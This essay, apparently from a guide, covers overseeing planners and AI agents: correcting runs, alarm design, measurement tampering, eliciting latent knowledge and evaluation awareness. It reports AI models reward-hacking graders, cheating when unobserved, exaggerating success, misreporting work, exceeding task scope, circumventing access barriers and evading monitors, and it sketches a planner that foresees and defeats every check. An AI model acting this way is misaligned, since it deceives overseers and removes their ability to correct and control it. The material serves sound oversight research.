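Someone who monitors a plan closely will see its errors, and this can distort their judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants could earn money for accurate forecasts. In one, they predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

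People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on a human. The pattern held even when people predicted air travel from US states, where their errors were about twice as large as the model's.

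An overseer should therefore compare the plan with the fallback, not with perfection. If 8% of the program's deliveries are late and 12% of the manager's own are, one late van is a poor reason to take over. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Allowing a few overrides, as in the vending experiment, might therefore also make people less likely to abandon a planner altogether.

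*Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which an algorithmic decision tool improved child protection decisions even though workers did not follow its predictions mechanically. The tool was particularly effective in complex and ambiguous cases.

### Correcting AI agents midway

With an AI agent, the overseer can also send a correction and let the run continue. Suppose that corrections rescue a fraction r of the runs that would have failed and derail a fraction d of those that would have succeeded. If a run has a probability p of failing, a correction helps on average when

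p > d/(r + d).

This condition comes from *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026). The condition is the stopping rule with d in place of V and r in place of L. If corrections rescue 30% of failing runs (r) and derail 10% of good ones (d), the overseer should correct only runs with more than a 25% chance of failing. In the study, results depended more on how the agent responded to corrections than on how accurately a monitor predicted failure. The paper recommends measuring r and d in a small pilot and not intervening in the first steps. If d is larger than r, letting several runs finish and choosing among the results is better.

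An agent may respond to a warning without correcting the underlying mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the fault entered and what happened next. In the larger of the two collections, of 88 runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of these no agent acted on the contradiction.

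An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some attempt to respond. None fully removed the fault. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so they soon got stuck again.

Detecting faults may still be useful. The sample contained only failures, so it excluded any run that succeeded because a response to a fault had worked. The classifications also depend on Claude's judgement. In 59% of the runs with a human label, Claude placed the fault within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive, though the two labels were not meant to be identical.

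Restoring an earlier state would often not have helped. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of runs, but nobody reran the tasks to test this.

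Restoring an agent's state does not undo what it has done to the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If its operators had restored its memory, the account would still have had the wrong name. In other systems, restored agents can repeat a payment they already made.

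### Matching the correction to the failure

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that corrections can help agents recover. The system examines an agent's current action and its five most recent steps. If the action is invalid, *Sentry* asks the agent for a valid one. If the agent is stuck, or its reasoning does not fit what it has observed, *Sentry* identifies the type of failure and retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries of that type. It then checks the agent's next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

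Ji and colleagues took 200 situations in which *Sentry* had intervened and continued each one twice from the same state, once with its guidance and once without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with guidance and in 33.5% without. The final score was better with guidance in 74 cases, the same in 101 and worse in 25, or one in eight.

Correcting agents unnecessarily did more harm than leaving them alone. On a shopping task, agents earned an average reward of 0.170 without help and 0.468 with *Sentry*, but only 0.136 when *Sentry* ran without its check on whether help was needed. Choosing lessons at random instead of matching them to the failure reduced performance by about 29% on average across two sets of tasks. The tests used two models much weaker than the best of 2026, so stronger agents may benefit less or respond differently.

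A fixed warning from another system shows why the diagnosis matters. The warning went off when a web page stopped changing, and it got one agent to stop repeating the same search. In a later task, the page had not changed because the agent was correctly selecting options for a product. After the warning, the agent left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

### Alarms that people can act on

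A person also needs to know what has gone wrong. An alarm that reads "Delivery abnormal, score 5.5" leaves the manager to work out the problem. A better alarm would read, "The plan needs the bridge to be open at 3.10. The police closed it at 2.50. The driver can turn off until 3.00, and the spare cake must leave by 3.30." This gives the failed condition, the evidence for it and the time left for each response. If the software has derived the conditions for every step, it can write most of this message even if nobody understands why the plan should work.

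Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built software of this kind for army units and teams of robots. It could warn that a team member was late or that a condition the plan required was not true when expected. It also weighed the value of each alert against the disruption to the user. For example, news that a robot is slightly off course may be useful, but not to someone dealing with an attack. The alerts were short, and users could open them for more detail. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. By contrast, an earlier study that Wilkins and colleagues cite found that 86% of alarms in a children's intensive care unit were false.

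An anomaly detector often cannot identify a failed condition, but it can still report which measurement caused the alarm and suggest what to check: "The van has stood still for 20 minutes. Its stops usually last 6 minutes at most. Call the driver." The message also has to reach someone who is expected to act on it, which did not happen with the 97 e-mails about Power Peg at Knight Capital.

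## When the observations themselves mislead

An overseer can only notice a failure that changes the readings. If the thermometer in the bakery's van has stuck at 4°C, the cake can melt without setting off the alarm. A working thermometer can mislead too. If the scheduling program tries thousands of ways to pack the van and picks the one with the lowest recorded temperature, it may pick one that puts the thermometer next to the cold-air vent, even if the cake is warm. And if the program had data showing that the manager inspects cakes only on Fridays, it could pack them properly on Fridays and cheaply on other days.

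### Faulty and badly chosen measures

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings. The station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and always shows "no wind", but the system could estimate the wind from the other instruments. It earns reward for doing this if its developers check its answers against a different station, but if they check against the jammed anemometer, it earns reward for answering "no wind".

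Real measures of AI systems have ordinary faults as well. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected some health scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 19 days after publishing it, because someone had misconfigured the test, HealthBench. HealthBench also tends to give longer answers higher scores. On the main version, the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. Adjusting for length reversed the ranking, with Astra at 58.3 and GPT-5.5 at 56.5.

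### Plans that win because of their readings

Suppose that 1% of the possible packing arrangements keep the cake cold, and that the thermometer gives a good reading for all of these and for 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 arrangements, 100 good ones and 495 bad ones pass, so 83% of those that pass are bad. Choosing the arrangement with the lowest reading can make this worse, because a thermometer at the vent reads lower than one beside a properly cooled cake.

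This can happen without the program intending to deceive anyone. Training can have the same effect on an AI model, because it strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the model got a high score for speeding up a training program without making the program more efficient. In another case, it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader would use to test that model.

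OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour on 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Such misbehaviour is often an exaggerated claim of confidence or success, which could mislead an overseer who relies on the agent's report. OpenAI thinks misbehaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish the task and from interpreting instructions too permissively.

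### Planners that know about the checks

A planner that can tell when someone is checking may behave well only then. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that they could cheat on. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative, and had picked the wording that seemed most likely to reveal an effect.

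Models also mention tests in their written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded. In Apollo's 2026 tests of Astra, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers, so its score no longer measured how well it could search.

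It is harder to establish how much this awareness changes behaviour. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model voiced such awareness. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, though unvoiced awareness still might.

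cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's investigators looked for signs of test awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model linked them to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The post complains that Anthropic barely estimates how large the effect on behaviour was, or in which direction it went.

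A model that suspects it is being tested can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security tasks, and Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not explicitly rule out internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake. If it exceeded the scope only because it correctly believed the environment was fake, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is.

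### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People cannot follow most of the sequences, but they can judge whether the predicted video looks good. The system learns to imitate their judgements and carries out the sequence whose predicted video it rates highest.

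One action sequence stops a robber, while another lets the robber take the diamond but tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. Both videos look equally good, so the search does not favor the first plan. Agents in MONA's toy experiment similarly learned to block a camera with a box. One commenter under *ARC's first technical report* argues that the search may even favor bad states that look good, because controlling an observation is easier than controlling the rest of the world.

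A better camera would only show a fake diamond more sharply. Several cameras could watch each other, and Christiano and colleagues think having many independent sensors is sensible. But the predictor can learn to predict every sensor's readings, and the search can then look for a plan that makes them all look good. Whether such a plan exists depends on how capable the system is, and the researchers want a method that works in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

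The researchers want a way to extract the predictor's own knowledge. To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that someone will hack it. They therefore want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter would not have to explain how the theft works. Cotra notes in the discussion that the theft's method can be beyond human understanding as long as people can understand the outcome.

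People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer, but two different reporters would do equally well on them. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out, while the *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
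| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A robber takes it and hacks the camera | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

Training can cover the first two rows but not a hack that the people labelling the videos cannot detect. If they mislabel some videos, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training would produce the human simulator, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

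### Detecting tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) made it possible to experiment on the vault scenario. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating several measurements so that they show success when the outcome is bad. They built four datasets, each with a trusted part, where the measurements were always right, and an untrusted part, where all of them could be positive although the outcome was bad. A detector had to tell these fake successes from real ones without seeing the true outcomes in training.

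| Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program has run? | Three readings of the vault's contents | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Will an AI in a story make its target profit? | Three inquiries by an auditor | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
| Did a text meet a certain condition? | Three changes that the condition should have triggered | The best method clearly beat the simple ones |
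| Is a piece of code correct? | Its test results | No method improved much on the simple ones |

The paper's text and its summary table disagree about how close the diamond detectors came to a model trained on the true outcomes.

The method that did best on the stories learns from cases in which the measurements disagree. If two readings indicate a diamond in the vault but the third does not, an attempt at tampering may have partly failed. The detector learns what such cases look like in the model's internal activity, then searches for the same signs in cases where every measurement is positive. A planner whose tampering never partly failed would give the detector no such cases to learn from. Roger and colleagues saw their text and code examples as unrealistic in that none contained a failed attempt that left strong evidence of tampering. They had also constructed the discrepancies themselves,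 so no AI had learned to tamper.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies that method to the vault. EleutherAI, a research group, tested a simple substitute for the method on "quirky" models, which make systematic mistakes in certain contexts, and reached an average AUROC of 0.95. Results with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, were much worse on tasks other than arithmetic.

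Physical sensors have a similar weakness. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) tested detectors of false data from pedestrian-counting sensors. When the false readings were consistent with one another, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities became much less accurate. All the detectors were also slow to detect a bias that grew over thirty days, because at any given hour it was smaller than the normal variation.

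### Harm after the last check

A plan can still fail later even if every reading is correct. Suppose the bakery freezes the wedding cake again, and this time the icing survives. The cake reaches the hotel at ten to four, cold and intact, and the kitchen staff sign for it. At eight o'clock, the filling thaws and the bottom tier collapses. The manager's checks ended at four, so the plan had met every milestone, limit and forecast.

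The manager can add a check at nine, which will not save this cake but may save the next one. The rule for spacing checks still applies, but the time the harm takes to come to light now counts as well. If the bakery sends n frozen cakes a day, each failure costs h pounds, the harm appears after d days, the manager reviews complaints every g days and the bakery can bear a loss of M pounds, the rule becomes

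n × h × (d + g) ≤ M.

If a failure costs £600, complaints arrive after three days, the manager reviews them weekly, and the bakery can afford to lose £6,000, it can send one frozen cake a day. If the harm took 300 days to appear, it could send only about one a month, and more frequent reviews would hardly change that.

AI developers face this problem when they release a model, because some of its worst behaviour may appear only afterwards. After several incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour in tests before release "remains challenging". In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low", because disclosures about models' behaviour in security tests had made the company less certain.

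### Which precautions help

| Precaution | Faulty measure | Plan selected for its readings | Planner that knows about the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Helps | Helps | Helps if the planner can't influence them all |
| Checks chosen after the plan is fixed | Helps if they use another measure | Helps | Helps if the choice is unpredictable |
| Measures kept out of training | No help | Helps | Little help |
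| Delayed audits | Helps | Helps | Helps if the planner can't alter the evidence |
| Limited stakes between audits | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss while the limits hold |

In the packing example, a second thermometer with the same error rate would reduce the share of bad arrangements among those that pass from 83% to 20%, and a third would reduce it to about 1%, provided the thermometers' errors are independent. If all three hang near the vent, the share stays at 83%. A phone call to the hotel kitchen is more useful than another thermometer from the same maker, because a cold vent cannot affect what the kitchen staff report.

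Checks chosen late seem to conflict with the advice to fix milestones and tolerances in advance. The manager can do both by writing down ten possible checks and their pass marks beforehand, then drawing three at random once the plan is final. Suppose a bad plan would pass seven of the ten. If the program knew which three the manager would use, it could choose a plan that passes them all. With a random draw, the chance that the bad plan passes is

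7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 ≈ 29%.

Arms inspectors could use unpredictable inputs in a similar way. Differential fuzz testing gives a system unusual inputs and compares its responses with those of a reference system. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that this method could detect representative attempts to tamper with radiation detectors.

Keeping a measure out of training prevents the planner from learning to satisfy that particular measure. OpenAI built several of its tests after it finished training Astra. One measured whether a model would respect a barrier such as a refusal of access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra cannot have trained on this test, but it may still have recognised that it was being tested. The protection also weakens if developers keep revising a model until it does well on the same test,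 because they are then selecting for the score themselves.

Delayed audits can find both harm that appears late and faulty metrics, as when OpenAI corrected its health scores. They need records that the planner cannot change, such as the hotel's own complaints book. But an audit cannot undo what has already happened, so for an irreversible step the overseer needs measures that block the action. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes such measures from monitoring after the fact, and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

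### A planner that foresees every check

A sufficiently capable planner would expect all these precautions. It could find out which sensors the overseer trusts, leave clean records for the auditors and behave well until one harmful action would gain it more than continued good behaviour. Late checks would not surprise it, and measures kept out of training would not help if it could guess what they measured. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case because they do not want to rely on the planner being less capable than this.

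Most failures don't require such a planner, though. A thermometer can stick, or a search can choose a lucky packing arrangement, without anyone foreseeing it. Even some deceptive behaviour in 2026 was easy to expose. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had said its solutions used different numbers from those in its code.

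This reply may become weaker as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, even though it generally respected restrictions better than Sol. But some precautions work even when the planner expects them. A planner that knows there will be a random draw still does not know the result, and knowing about a spending limit does not help the planner exceed it if the limit is reliably enforced.

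A planner that waits before misusing money is harder to guard against. If the manager raises the spending limit after every good month, such a planner can gain access to a large sum just by continuing to deliver cakes. The manager should therefore base the limit on what the bakery can afford to lose, however good the planner's record is.
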